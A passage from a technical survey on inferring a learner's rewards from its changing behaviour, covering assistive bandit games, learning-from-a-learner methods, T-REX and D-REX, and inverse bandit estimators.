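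The robot can solve this by exploring on the person's behalf. The proof requires only that the person most often request the option with the highest average reward so far. The robot tries every option on a schedule that becomes sparser but never ends, and otherwise picks the most requested option. The person's averages then approach the true payoffs, so their requests come to favour the best option. A robot that never sees a reward can therefore make the team consistent, even if the person would have explored too little alone to find the best option.

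### A poor player who is easy to help

A person using a very simple strategy called win-stay-lose-shift chooses the same option again after a success and switches to another at random after a failure. If two options succeed 80% and 40% of the time, this person will keep choosing the worse one a quarter of the time, however long they practise, because they remember only the last result.

But each request shows the robot exactly what happened in the previous round, because the person repeats a choice after a success and switches after a failure. The robot can therefore work out every reward, keep the records that the person doesn't, and play as well as if it had seen the rewards. Chan and colleagues prove that the team can achieve the lowest regret possible in the ordinary game.

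They tested this in simulations with four options, 50 rounds and rewards of 0 or 1. For each of five learning strategies, they trained a neural network to act as the robot. They also trained a robot on the assumption that the person already knew the payoffs but chose at random 10% of the time. The table gives the average change in total reward compared with the person playing alone.

| How the person learns | Robot with the correct model | Robot that assumes the person knows the payoffs |
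|---|---|---|
| **Win-stay-lose-shift** | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| **ε-greedy:** picks the best average so far, or at random 10% of the time | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| **Upper credible limit:** ranks options by an optimistic estimate, then chooses noisily | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| **Thompson sampling:** picks each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| **Gittins index:** balances exploration and reward almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

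With the correct model, win-stay-lose-shift improved more than any other strategy, and the team's regret fell to 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted player. The Gittins player had little room to improve and did slightly worse with the robot. This loss came from imperfect training, since a robot that copied the person's requests would have lost nothing. For four of the five strategies, a robot that assumed the person already knew the payoffs was worse than no robot.

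These results show that a person who plays better alone won't necessarily do better with help, but they don't show that a good player's payoffs are hard to infer. In a separate test, an observer watched five choices without intervening and estimated the payoffs. Chan and colleagues scored each estimate by the logarithm of the probability density it gave to the true payoffs, where 0 is no better than the observer's starting beliefs. The estimates scored 0.95 when the player used win-stay-lose-shift, 0.94 for the near-optimal Gittins strategy, and 0.02 for Thompson sampling.

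These two informative strategies both involve little randomness. Chan and colleagues varied the randomness of the ε-greedy and Thompson strategies and found that learners using the more deterministic versions tended to be easier to help. Across the strategies they tested, the more information the first five choices carried about the best option, the lower the team's regret (a correlation of −0.82). They also prove that for the robot to choose the best of four options 95% of the time, the person's requests must carry at least 0.9 bits of information about which option that is.

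Random choice does more harm when the person is still learning, because the robot relies on the person's choices to learn about the rewards. Suppose there are two options, and successes and failures are equally common. A perfect win-stay-lose-shift player conveys 1 bit about each result. A player who does the opposite of the rule 10% of the time conveys only 0.53 bits, because a switch no longer always means failure. If an agent already knows its options' values, its errors can instead reveal how close those values are.

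A learner that performs even better can reveal even less. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study no-regret learners, whose average regret tends to zero, with an observer who also sees only states and actions. They prove that the observer can identify the best option but cannot, in general, tell how much better it is than the others, because the learner may happen to pick that option from the first round and never try another.

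The robot in the assistive game can avoid this problem by changing what the person experiences. Chan and colleagues also studied a version in which the robot moves first and either picks an option or lets the person choose. The trained robot tended to begin by trying all the options, so that the person could estimate each one well. It then let the person choose for a while, and finally kept picking the option the person's choices had favoured. When the robot assumed that the person already knew the payoffs, it skipped the first stage.

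To the person, the robot's early choices are like slips because they produce outcomes the person did not ask for. But the robot can choose what to show and stop once the person has seen enough, while slips happen at random and never stop.

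## Recovering rewards from successive improvements

An observer can also infer a learner's goals without modelling how it reacts to each outcome. Suppose the observer knows how the learner behaved last month and how it behaves now. If the change was an improvement by the learner's own standard, it is evidence of what that standard is, whatever experiences caused it.

*Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with two friends, Alice and Bob, who share no language. Alice practises an unfamiliar board game against her grandfather until she can beat him, while Bob watches. Bob can't ask about the rules, but he can see which moves Alice gives up and which she keeps. The question is whether he can work out the aim of the game and then play better than Alice or her grandfather.

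### Soft policy improvement

Jacq and colleagues assume that the learner improves in distinct steps. At each step it works out the action values of its current policy, π₁, and then adopts a new one:

π₂(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q₁(s, a))

This is the Boltzmann formula applied to the values of the old policy. Q₁ also includes a bonus for keeping future choices random, which shrinks as β rises. An observer who knows both policies, β, γ and the transition probabilities can then calculate a reward function:

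r̄(s, a) = (1/β) × [ln π₂(a | s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) KL(s′)]

KL(s′) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies in the next state, which is the average of ln(π₁/π₂) over the actions π₁ would choose there. It is 0 if the policies agree and grows as they move apart. The proof has three steps:

1. Taking logarithms of the first formula shows that (1/β) ln π₂ equals Q₁ plus an amount that depends only on the state.
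2. Potential shaping has exactly this effect on action values, so (1/β) ln π₂ is the action value of π₁ under a shaped version of the true reward.
3. An action value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Subtracting the second part, which equals −γ/β times the average KL, leaves the shaped reward.

Suppose the folk lover from the music app has β = 1 and starts by choosing at random. In the archive, a record is worth 2 units and giving up is worth 0, so the second policy plays a record 88% of the time. At the menu, jazz is worth 1. Opening the archive is worth 0.9 × (1 + 0.69) = 1.52, where 1 is the average reward from a random choice in the archive and 0.69 is the bonus for randomness. The second policy therefore opens the archive 63% of the time. From these two policies the observer gets:

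| Action | True reward | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Play jazz | 1 | −0.99 |
| Open the archive | 0 | −0.07 |
| Play a record | 2 | −0.13 |
| Give up | 0 | −2.13 |

The recovered rewards differ from the true ones only by potential shaping, so a listener with either set would eventually open the archive 71% of the time. The observer can therefore work out this final rate after seeing the listener move only from 50% to 63%.

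The method leaves the same ambiguity as a settled noisy policy. Jacq and colleagues prove that shaping never changes an improvement step, so the folk lover and the browser, whose settled choices are identical, would also pass through identical policies while learning. Their reactions to single outcomes can still differ. Comparing two policies does have the advantage that the observer doesn't have to wait for the learner to settle.

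The policies must keep some randomness for this to work. An ordinary improvement step moves all the probability to the action with the highest value. The observer would then learn which action was best but not by how much, and ln π₂ would be minus infinity for every other action. Jacq and colleagues add that such a step doesn't fit a learner that is still exploring. As with a fixed policy, an observer with limited data needs the learner to take the worse actions often enough to measure their probabilities.

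### Tests on other kinds of learner

Jacq and colleagues first tried the formula on a small grid, with β = 3.3 and exact knowledge of two successive policies. The first policy was random and scored −19.7, and the second scored 0.72. An agent trained on the recovered reward scored 5.68, the highest score possible.

The observer then received only 1,000 recorded moves from each policy. It always assumed that the learner used soft policy improvement with a β of 1.4, but this β was wrong, and the learner often improved by a different method.

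| How the learner improved | Improvements observed | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Soft policy improvement** | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| **Soft value iteration** | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| **Q-learning** | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| **Random steps towards the best policy** | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

Jacq and colleagues conclude that the observer equals or outperforms the learner in every case. When the learner was a Q-learner, the kind in Giles and Chan's result about slips, the observer's average was slightly lower than the learner's, but the difference was well within the variation between runs.

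Jacq and colleagues scored the observer on four simulated robots, using a scale where 0 is the learner's first observed policy and 1 is its last. The observer reached 1.54 on Reacher (an arm), 1.40 on HalfCheetah and 1.53 on Ant (both runners), but −0.99 on Hopper, a one-legged robot. The learners had not finished training, so the observer could score above 1 without recovering the true reward. Hopper often falls over early in training, and Jacq and colleagues suspect that the observer mistook lying on the ground for a goal.

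### Fitting the steps of a gradient learner

Many learning programs change their policies gradually. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume that the learner adjusts the parameters of its policy in whichever direction raises its expected reward fastest. They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the type of ground a robot is on. With w for the policy parameters and θ for the reward weights, one step is:

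w(t+1) = w(t) + η(t) G(t) θ

Here η is the learning rate. G is a matrix showing how much the expected total of each feature would change if the learner changed each policy parameter slightly. The observer picks the weights that best explain the observed steps, Δ(t) = w(t+1) − w(t), by minimising

Σ ‖Δ(t) − η(t) G(t) θ‖²

This is an ordinary least-squares problem, with the solution θ̂ = (Σ η²GᵀG)⁻¹ Σ ηGᵀΔ.

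In the apple and banana example without slips, suppose the learner presses A with probability σ(w), starting from w = 0, and an apple is worth 2 units more than a banana. At w = 0, the chance of an apple rises by 0.25 for each unit of w. With η = 1, the learner raises w by 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 and then presses A 62% of the time. The observer divides this step by 0.25 and gets the correct difference in value, 2.

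Assuming soft policy improvement would give the wrong answer here. Because the learner has only one choice to make, the formula reduces to (1/β) ln π₂, and at β = 1 the observer would infer a gap of 0.5. The formula applies when the new policy is the learner's full response to its current values, but a gradient learner has moved only part of the way. This is probably why the method of Jacq and colleagues failed when Ramponi and colleagues tested it on a gradient learner.

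A slow learner with strong preferences can take the same steps as a fast learner with weak ones, so an observer who doesn't know the learning rate can't tell them apart. The observer has the same problem separating β from the scale of the rewards. Ramponi and colleagues alternate between estimating the learning rates and the reward weights, but only the ratios between the estimated weights are reliable.

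They tested the method on a grid with five kinds of area, whose reward weights were −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. When the observer knew the policy parameters and could estimate G accurately, one learning step was enough to recover the weights. With only five trajectories of 20 moves per policy, the observer's estimate of G was noisy, but it still recovered the weights if it saw several learning steps.

Their theory is less optimistic about extra steps. For d policy parameters, q reward weights, n trajectories per policy and m learning steps, the limit on the error is proportional to

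(1/λ) × √(dq/n) × (√(ln(dq)/m) + √(dq))

If dq = 100 and λ stays the same, increasing the number of steps from 1 to 100 lowers this limit by only 16%, while using four times as many trajectories per policy halves it. However, λ depends on how well the observed steps distinguish between sets of weights, and it is close to zero if two different sets would have produced nearly the same steps. Extra steps therefore help most when the learner's policies differ in ways that depend on different weights.

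In a second experiment, the observer had to estimate the policy parameters from trajectories. It recovered the weights for all four kinds of learner, including a Q-learner, although only one of them followed the gradient directly. Ramponi and colleagues also compared their method with others on Reacher and Hopper, and it did well on both. The comparison favoured their method, because they supplied it with suitable features. On Hopper these features were just the distance moved and the size of the action, while the competing methods had to learn a reward function with a neural network.

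### Estimating policies that keep changing

These methods need the learner's policy at several points in time, but an observer normally sees only trajectories. Estimating the policies is easier if the learner holds each one fixed while it collects experience, as the robots did. If the policy changes after every trajectory, as in Giles and Chan's simulations, the observer has just one trajectory from each policy.

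Sivakumar and colleagues respond by grouping neighbouring trajectories into bundles and treating each bundle as if a single policy had produced it. Like Ramponi and colleagues, they assume a gradient learner, but they represent the reward with a neural network, so nobody has to choose reward features. They also assume that the learning rate is small and that the observer knows it. A small rate keeps the policies within a bundle similar, and knowing the rate lets the observer infer the reward's magnitude from the size of a step.

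A larger bundle gives the observer more data but mixes policies that differ more. If each bundle holds B trajectories of T moves, and the policy changes by at most c from one trajectory to the next, the average squared error in the estimated policy is at most

4γ(B − 1)c / (1 − γ) + 4K / (BT) + 2c²(B − 1)²

K depends on how many policies the observer considers possible and how certain it wants to be. As the bundle grows, the middle term falls and the other two rise, so an intermediate size is best. The best size is smaller for a learner that changes faster.

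Sivakumar and colleagues used bundles of 15 trajectories, each 15 moves long, and a learning rate of 0.00075. A new policy trained on the recovered reward scored 57.8 on average, compared with 57.5 for the learner's own policy. The score fell to 46.9 when the observer represented the policy with a neural network that had 32 hidden units, while the learner's had 16.

The error limit doesn't explain this success. With the γ of 0.999 used there, the limit's first term alone exceeds the largest possible error, 1, unless c is below about 0.00002. A learner that changed so slowly could alter its choice probabilities by no more than about 9 percentage points over all 5,000 trajectories, which is too little to learn the task.

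### Ranking earlier and later behaviour

An observer can use the premise of improvement without any model of how the learner improves. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduce a method called T-REX, which starts from trajectories ranked from worst to best. A neural network assigns a reward to each state, and R is the sum of these rewards along a trajectory. The model gives the probability that trajectory j ranks above trajectory i as

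exp(R_j) / (exp(R_i) + exp(R_j))

Training adjusts the network to make the given rankings as probable as possible. The observer needs to see only the states the demonstrator passed through, not its actions.

The rankings normally come from a person or from true scores. In one experiment, though, Brown and colleagues ranked a learner's trajectories by time, treating each as better than all the earlier ones. They then trained new robots on the inferred rewards and measured how far the robots travelled:

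| Robot and demonstrations | Best demonstration | Ranked by true score | Ranked by time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 |
| Hopper, worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 |
| Hopper, worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 |
| Ant, worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Ant, worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

Counting two further sets, the robots trained on time-ranked demonstrations beat the best demonstration in seven cases out of eight. The exception, Ant's larger set, also went badly with the true ranking, so the time order can't be the main cause. (The experiment was not entirely free of true scores, since they determined which trajectories went into each set.)

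Time order is only a rough guide to quality, because a learner's performance varies from run to run. On Hopper, T-REX tolerated rankings with up to about 15% of the pairs in the wrong order. Suppose a learner improves by 1 point on average between recordings, and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. Ranking nine recordings by time would put about 17% of the pairs in the wrong order. With 24 recordings the figure falls to 7%, because a larger share of the pairs are far apart in time.

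The effect of ranking errors depends on more than how many there are. People ranking pairs of video-game recordings were right 63% of the time for Beam Rider and 59% for Enduro. With these rankings, T-REX did as well on Beam Rider as it did with perfect rankings, but its average score on Enduro fell from 587 to 0.03.

### Noise that the observer adds

If the demonstrator isn't improving, the observer can create the ranking artificially. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) describes D-REX, in which the observer trains a policy to copy the demonstrator, then makes the copy act at random on a fixed share of its steps. The observer repeats this with different shares to get runs of varying quality, ranks the runs with less noise above those with more, and passes the ranking to T-REX.

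The method assumes that the demonstrator does better than chance and that more noise makes behaviour worse. Anything that becomes more common as noise increases is therefore probably bad, anything that becomes rarer is probably good, and anything that stays the same probably doesn't matter. Agents trained on the resulting rewards beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. The score rose from 188 to 973 on HalfCheetah but fell from 14 to −9.5 on Pong, a simple tennis game.

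The paper also gives a reason why rankings reduce ambiguity. An optimal policy shows only that one way of behaving is better than the rest, while a full ranking also puts the rest in order. The ranking therefore rules out at least as many reward functions as an optimal policy does. It also rules out the reward function that is zero everywhere, under which any behaviour is optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) studies whether an observer can provably recover the rewards from imperfect demonstrations alone.

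In D-REX, the observer adds the noise without knowing θ, so the noisy runs can't contain more information about θ than the original demonstrations did. They make that information easier to use by showing what happens when the demonstrator's behaviour breaks down. D-REX therefore doesn't show that noise makes a demonstrator more informative. In Giles and Chan's simulations, by contrast, the learner itself slips, and the slips change what it does next.

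### A learner that gets worse

People often get worse at a task before they get better, and so do many programs. Suppose a player is learning to slide a puck to a target 5 metres away, and the penalty is the square of the puck's distance from the target. The observer sees where the puck stops but doesn't know where the target is. The player's first shot goes 4 metres, for a penalty of 1. The player then overcorrects and sends the puck 6.5 metres, for a penalty of 2.25. The third shot goes 5 metres, for a penalty of 0.

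An observer who assumes that every shot is better than the one before will conclude that the target is closer to 6.5 metres than to 4, and closer to 5 than to 6.5, which puts it between 5.25 and 5.75 metres. This is wrong, but the observer cannot detect the error from the three shots because they are consistent with the assumption.

A gradient observer can do better. The slope of the penalty was 2 at the first shot and 3 at the second, so learning rates of 1.25 and 0.5 would produce exactly these corrections. An observer who knows the rates can infer a target of 5 metres from either correction. One who doesn't know them can use only the directions of the corrections, which correctly but imprecisely place the target between 4 and 6.5 metres. Ramponi and colleagues likewise note that their method requires the learner to follow the gradient but not to improve at every step.

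Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume even less. Their no-regret learner can get worse at any time, but an observer may never be able to infer from its behaviour how much better the best option is than the others.

The learner's goal may also change. A listener who moves from jazz to folk may be discovering a taste they already had or acquiring a new one, and an observer who assumes a fixed goal will mistake the second case for the first. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) studies gradient learners whose reward function changes abruptly at unknown times. Its estimation method gives new evidence a constant weight instead of a shrinking one, so the estimate can follow these changes.

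### How slips affect the comparison

Slips can make each improvement harder to measure. Suppose the observer estimates each policy of the two-button gradient learner from 100 presses. Without slips, w moves by 0.5 in the first step, and the observer measures this change with a standard error of about 0.29. With a slip probability of 0.2, the buttons differ in value by 1.2 units instead of 2, so w moves by only 0.3, while the standard error hardly changes.

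The observer can compensate by comparing policies that are further apart. After five steps without slips, w has moved by 1.95, more than five times the standard error. Jacq and colleagues similarly gave the observer only every fifth update for Hopper and Ant, whose recordings were noisier. However, a formula for a single step then no longer describes the change exactly.

Slips can also make a step larger, by taking the learner somewhere it rarely goes. Suppose a folk lover who learns by gradient steps opens the archive in 5% of sessions and chooses at random once there. With η = 1, the parameter for playing a record moves by 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.25 × 2 = 0.02 in one step. Now suppose the app carries out the wrong choice 20% of the time, both at the menu and in the archive, so the folk lover reaches the archive in 23% of sessions. The difference in value between choosing a record and choosing to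 give up shrinks from 2 units to 1.2, but the parameter moves by 0.06, almost three times as far. The observer also sees more than four times as many choices in the archive from which to measure the change.

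## Why slower convergence can supply more evidence

Giles and Chan suspected that slips helped their Q-learner by making it slower to settle. The reasoning behind this has four steps:

1. A settled agent's choices depend on its reward function only through its final policy, so an observer can never learn more from them than that policy contains.
2. A learner passes through many policies on the way. These can differ clearly between two reward functions even when the final policies are the same or nearly the same.
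3. Once the learner has settled, it tells the observer no more than a settled agent would.
4. The longer the learner takes to settle, the more choices it makes under those other policies, and the more the observer can find out.

The last step doesn't follow, because a learner can also spend a long time making choices unrelated to its rewards.

### The most a settled policy can reveal

Suppose someone simply told the observer the settled policy, π, including the exact probability of every action. Watching the agent would then add nothing, because each trajectory is a random draw from π and depends on θ in no other way. The cumulative information M therefore has a ceiling that holds for any number of trajectories:

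M ≤ H(θ) − H(θ | π)

Suppose a listener ranks jazz, folk and opera, and the observer thinks all six possible orders are equally likely, so there are log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits to learn. A settled listener who always plays their favourite has only three possible policies, so the observer learns at most log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, even after a thousand sessions. The observer still doesn't know which genre comes second, which is the remaining 1 bit. If the listener instead starts by playing all three genres, then drops their least favourite, and later drops their second favourite, the observer can learn the whole order.

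This ceiling matters less for a Boltzmann agent. Its policy usually changes at least slightly with θ, so the ceiling may equal all of the observer's initial uncertainty. That is probably true on Giles and Chan's grid, where no two of the 25 reward functions seem likely to produce exactly the same policy. If so, the stationary demonstrator fell behind the Q-learner there because its evidence came in slowly rather than because it ran out.

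The average evidence that one choice gives for the true θ over a rival θ′, in nats, is

D = Σ π(a | θ) × ln [π(a | θ) / π(a | θ′)], summing over all actions a

Suppose the observer already knows that the listener likes folk best and wants to know whether jazz or opera comes second. Once settled, the listener plays folk 98% of the time, the second favourite 1.5% and the least favourite 0.5%. Each choice then gives an average of 0.011 nats of evidence, so it takes about 270 choices to reach odds of 20 to 1. Earlier, when the listener played folk only half the time, the second favourite 37.5% and the least favourite 12.5%, each choice gave an average of 0.27 nats, and about 11 choices would have been enough. A listener who stayed in that early state for fifty choices instead of ten would give the observer much more evidence.

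### The inverse bandit problem

Guo and colleagues give the strongest formal support for this argument. In what they call the inverse bandit problem, a learner chooses among K options, or "arms", for T rounds. Each arm gives a random reward between 0 and 1 with an unknown average, and one arm has the highest average. The observer sees which arm the learner pulls in each round, but not the rewards, and tries to estimate every arm's average from this single record. The observer also knows the highest average, but not which arm has it. Without knowing that value, the observer could estimate only the differences between the arms' averages, because raising every reward by the same amount would not change the learner's behaviour.

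Unlike an observer of a settled learner, this observer can see how long the learner kept trying each of the inferior arms.

Their first theorem limits how well any observer can do. Let n be the number of times the learner pulls a particular inferior arm, with expected value E[n]. For arms that pay 1 or 0, with averages between 0.25 and 0.75, the expected error in that arm's estimated average is at least

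(1/16) × min(1/√E[n], 1)

The minimum is 0.00625 with 100 pulls and 0.000625 with 10,000 pulls, so an observer needs 100 times as many pulls to lower it by a factor of ten.

(Strictly, the theorem concerns the worse of two cases. An observer who always guessed 0.4 would make no error if the answer happened to be 0.4, so no theorem can rule out a small error in every single case.)

The proof compares two sets of arms that are identical except that one arm's average differs by a small amount, δ. Only pulls of that arm help tell the two sets apart, and each pull supplies at most (16/3)δ² nats of evidence on average. If δ is 0.03, 100 pulls supply at most about half a nat. Even the best test would then pick the wrong set, and so misestimate the arm's average, at least a quarter of the time.

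Guo and colleagues point out that the same minimum applies to an observer who sees every reward. The minimum comes from the randomness of the payouts, which also limits the learner. Someone who averaged 100 payouts from an arm that pays half the time would be off by about 0.04, roughly six times the theorem's minimum. So the theorem shows that an observer can't learn much about an arm the learner hardly tries, but not that the observer will learn a lot about one it tries often.

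### Reading a gap from the moment a learner gives up

To show that observers can come close to this limit, Guo and colleagues designed estimators for two standard kinds of learner.

**Successive elimination** pulls all the remaining arms in turn and keeps an average for each. It also keeps a margin of error, C, which shrinks as the number of pulls of each arm, n, grows:

C(n) = √(2 ln T / n)

When an arm's average falls more than 2C below the best average, the learner drops that arm permanently. At that moment the gap between the two averages must be close to 2C. The observer can calculate C by counting the pulls, even though it can't see the averages. If T = 10,000 and the learner drops an arm after 295 pulls, C is 0.25, so the arm is about 0.5 worse than the best one.

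**Upper confidence bound** (UCB) learners never drop an arm. They score each arm by adding a margin C to its average, then pull the arm with the highest score. A neglected arm has a wide margin, so its score eventually overtakes the others and the learner tries it again. When the learner switches from a poor arm back to the best one, the two arms' scores are almost equal, so the gap between their averages is close to the difference between their margins. The observer estimates the gap from the last such switch. If the learner has pulled the poor arm 62 times and the best arm 9,938 times by then, the margins are 0.545 and 0.043, and the estimated gap is 0.50.

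The estimators' error is at most a constant times √(ln(E[n]√K) / E[n]). Apart from the constant and the logarithm, this matches the minimum in the first theorem. An observer who never sees a reward can therefore do nearly as well as one who sees them all, because the learner's decision to give up an arm reflects the average reward it received.

The observer has to know the formula for the margin. If it doesn't know the constants, it can still infer that one arm is twice as far behind the best as another, but not how far behind either is. Guessing a constant and applying it to total pull counts doesn't work. For the UCB learner above, the simple formula √(ln T / n) gives a gap of 0.39 instead of 0.50, and a longer record would not correct the error.

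With only two arms, the learner's regret is the gap, Δ, times the number of pulls of the worse arm. The observer's error is therefore roughly proportional to √(Δ / regret). If the learner loses four times as much reward while learning, the observer's error halves.

### Making the learner slower on purpose

An efficient learner gives the observer little evidence. With the margin above, the number of pulls of a poor arm grows only as ln T, so the error falls as 1/√(ln T). Halving the error would require extending a run of 10,000 rounds to about 10¹⁶ rounds.

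Guo and colleagues therefore added a setting, α, that widens the learner's margins. It replaces ln T in the formula with (Tᵅ − 1)/α. At T = 10,000, this term is close to 9.2 when α is near 0 and rises to 36 at α = 0.25. The learner then pulls a poor arm about four times as often before giving it up, and the observer's error roughly halves.

The main simulations used two arms with average payouts of 1 and 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. They compared α = 0.15 with α = 0.25 over runs of 500 to 5,000 rounds, and each simulation was repeated 100 times. The learner with the higher α had more regret, and the observer estimated its rewards more accurately. When squared error was plotted against regret instead of time, the results for both settings fell on the same line, with a slope close to −1 on logarithmic scales. Doubling the regret therefore cut the squared error by about half, as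 the theory predicts.

In another simulation, with four arms whose average rewards were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, the observer made the largest errors on the worst arm because the learner gave it up soonest. The same thing happened in a test based on real battery-charging data, where each arm was a charging method and the reward was the battery's lifetime. One method gave a similar lifetime at high and low temperatures, but at low temperatures that lifetime was closer to the best method's. The learner took longer to reject the method at low temperatures, and the observer estimated its lifetime more accurately.

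These experiments support the claim that slower convergence can supply more evidence, at least when the observer knows the learner's rule. However, the learner in these experiments was slow because it was cautious.

### When noise causes the delay

A learner may also be slow because its rewards are noisy, and then the observer may gain nothing. In the battery test, Guo and colleagues made the margin proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so that the learner gave up on arms more slowly when lifetimes varied more. Doubling σ then makes the learner pull a poor arm about four times as often before giving it up. But the average of n rewards has a standard error of σ/√n, which stays the same when σ doubles and n quadruples. The observer sees about four times as many pulls but estimates the gap no more accurately. Raising α instead increases n without changing σ, so the estimate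 improves.

Noisy rewards blur the connection between an arm's true average and the learner's behaviour, because the observer cannot see the randomness in the payouts. Giles and Chan's observer, by contrast, can see every slip and allow for it, so the extra experience does not blur the evidence in the same way. This makes it more plausible that a delay due to slips would help, but slips also bring the values of the actions closer together, which makes each choice less informative. Guo and colleagues' theorems don't show which effect is larger, because their learners always get the arm they choose.

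### A slow learner that reveals almost nothing

Guo and colleagues also give a counterexample to the idea that long exploration is enough. An "explore-then-commit" learner, which is also a no-regret learner, pulls arms at random for about T^(2/3) rounds, then picks the arm with the best average so far and pulls only that one until the end. If T is one million, it explores for about 10,000 rounds. With four arms, that is about 2,500 pulls of each, enough for the learner to estimate every average to within about 0.01.

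The learner's first 10,000 choices are random regardless of the rewards, and its next 990,000 are all the same arm. The rewards affect the record only by determining which arm the learner commits to, so with four arms the observer can get at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits about the rewards from the whole record. The learner would have pulled a rejected arm just as often whether it was slightly worse than the chosen arm or almost worthless.

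The table shows roughly how many times each learner pulls the worse of two arms when T = 10,000, ignoring luck:

| Learner | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| **Successive elimination** | 295 | 1,179 |
| **Upper confidence bound** | 62 | 214 |
| **Explore-then-commit** | 232 | 232 |

At a gap of 0.5, the explore-then-commit learner tries the worse arm almost four times as often as the UCB learner, but an observer can infer the gap only from the UCB learner's pulls. Slow learning therefore helps an observer only if the rewards affect how the learning proceeds, for example by changing when the learner gives up an arm or how often it returns to one. The counterexample is also one reason an observer needs to know more about a learner than that its regret is low.

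Giles and Chan's Q-learner passes this test for most of its training, but its earliest training is closer to explore-then-commit. The learner chooses at random in each cell until the effect of a reward has spread back to it, so these early choices don't depend on the reward's value. Slips that only prolong this stage would slow convergence without helping the observer. They help only if they prolong the later stage, when the learner's estimates already depend on θ but have not yet settled.

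### Options with features in common

In an ordinary bandit, pulling one arm gives no information about the others. But most real options share features, so a listener who gives up on one opera recording probably has doubts about similar ones.

Guha, James and colleagues (2024) extend the inverse bandit problem to this case in *One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits*. Each arm is a list of d numbers describing its features, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them. The observer tries to recover the weights from one record of a learner that uses phased elimination, which works in phases of increasing length and applies a stricter standard in each. The average reward of an arm that survives until phase k is probably within 4 × 2⁻ᵏ of the best arm's, which is 0.5 for phase 3 and about 0.06 for phase 6.

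The observer uses only arms that the learner drops in the last phase, because it can estimate their rewards most precisely. It picks d of them that differ from the best arm in well-separated directions, then finds the weights that best fit their estimated rewards. If the chosen arms were too similar, small errors in the estimated rewards would become large errors in the weights.

Guha and colleagues prove that the error shrinks in proportion to T^(−(ω−1)/(2ω)), where ω is greater than 1 and describes how smoothly the set of arms curves around the best one. If ω = 2, halving the error takes 16 times as many rounds. As ω grows, this approaches 4 times as many, the best any method could achieve. With an efficient learner and unrelated arms, halving the error would take far more, an increase from 10,000 rounds to 10¹⁶. The method needs enough arms close to the best one, and the observer must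 be able to see which arms the learner is still considering in each phase.

Shared features can also make a settled learner more informative. In a contextual bandit, the available arms and their features change from round to round, as when a shop's stock changes. A settled learner makes a new comparison each time the options change, so its final policy contains much more information about the weights.

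Kong, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits without Rewards*, use this in a method that treats the early learning period as a nuisance. Their observer throws away the first part of the record and looks for weights that reproduce as many of the later choices as possible. Suppose that, after the discarded part, the learner picks a wrong arm with probability at most η, which must be below one half. The observer's own error rate is then at most

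(observer's excess disagreement with the learner) / (1 − 2η)

The excess is measured against a perfect chooser, who would also sometimes disagree with the learner. The observer's error rate is at most 1.25 times the excess if η = 0.1, and at most 5 times if η = 0.4. A slow learner is bad for this observer, who must either discard more of the record or accept a larger η. The proof requires a limit on the rate of mistakes in every later round. Kong and colleagues argue that standard no-regret learners meet this requirement, but their argument limits only the average rate.

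The two methods are compatible because their observers have different aims. Kong and colleagues want the observer to choose well in similar situations. Doubling all the weights would leave the best arm the same in every round, so an observer can't infer the size of the weights from a settled learner's choices. An observer who needs to know how much worse the rejected options were has to use the choices the learner made before it settled.

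### True rewards and the learner's beliefs

Estimates of the true averages improve slowly when the learner is efficient. This is partly why Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, instead try to recover the learner's own estimates of the gaps at each round.

They consider learners that choose at random but favour arms that seem likely to be the best. The best-known example is Thompson sampling, in which the learner draws a plausible value for each arm from its current beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest draw. The exact probability of each choice is hard to calculate, so they use a close approximation:

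q(a) = v((μ(a) − κ) / σ(a))

Here q(a) is the probability of choosing arm a, μ(a) is the learner's current estimate of the arm's average reward, and σ(a) is the learner's uncertainty about that estimate. The function v rises from 0 to 1, like the cumulative normal distribution, and κ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The observer can run this formula backwards. If it knows the learner's initial uncertainty and the variance of the payouts, it can work out σ(a) from the number of pulls alone. It then applies the inverse of v to each probability to get z(a), and the believed gap between the most-pulled arm, b, and any other arm is

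z(b)σ(b) − z(a)σ(a)

κ cancels out. Suppose the initial variance of the learner's beliefs and the variance of the payouts are both 1, so that σ = 1/√(1 + n) after n pulls. The learner has pulled arm A 8 times and arm B 3 times, so its uncertainties are 1/3 and 1/2. It now chooses A with probability 84% and B with probability 16%. If v is the cumulative normal distribution, the z values are 1 and −1, and the learner must believe that A is better by 1/3 + 1/2 = 0.83.

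### Why the inversion fails after convergence

Now suppose the learner still believes in a gap of 0.83 after pulling A 999 times and B 15 times. It is much more certain, and chooses B only 0.15% of the time. An observer who estimated this probability from 100 choices would have an 86% chance of seeing no pulls of B, and the formula would then give an infinite gap. If the observer saw one pull of B, the estimates would be 1% for the probability and 0.66 for the gap. The inverse of v is very steep near 0 and 1, so a small error in the probability there causes a large error in the gap.

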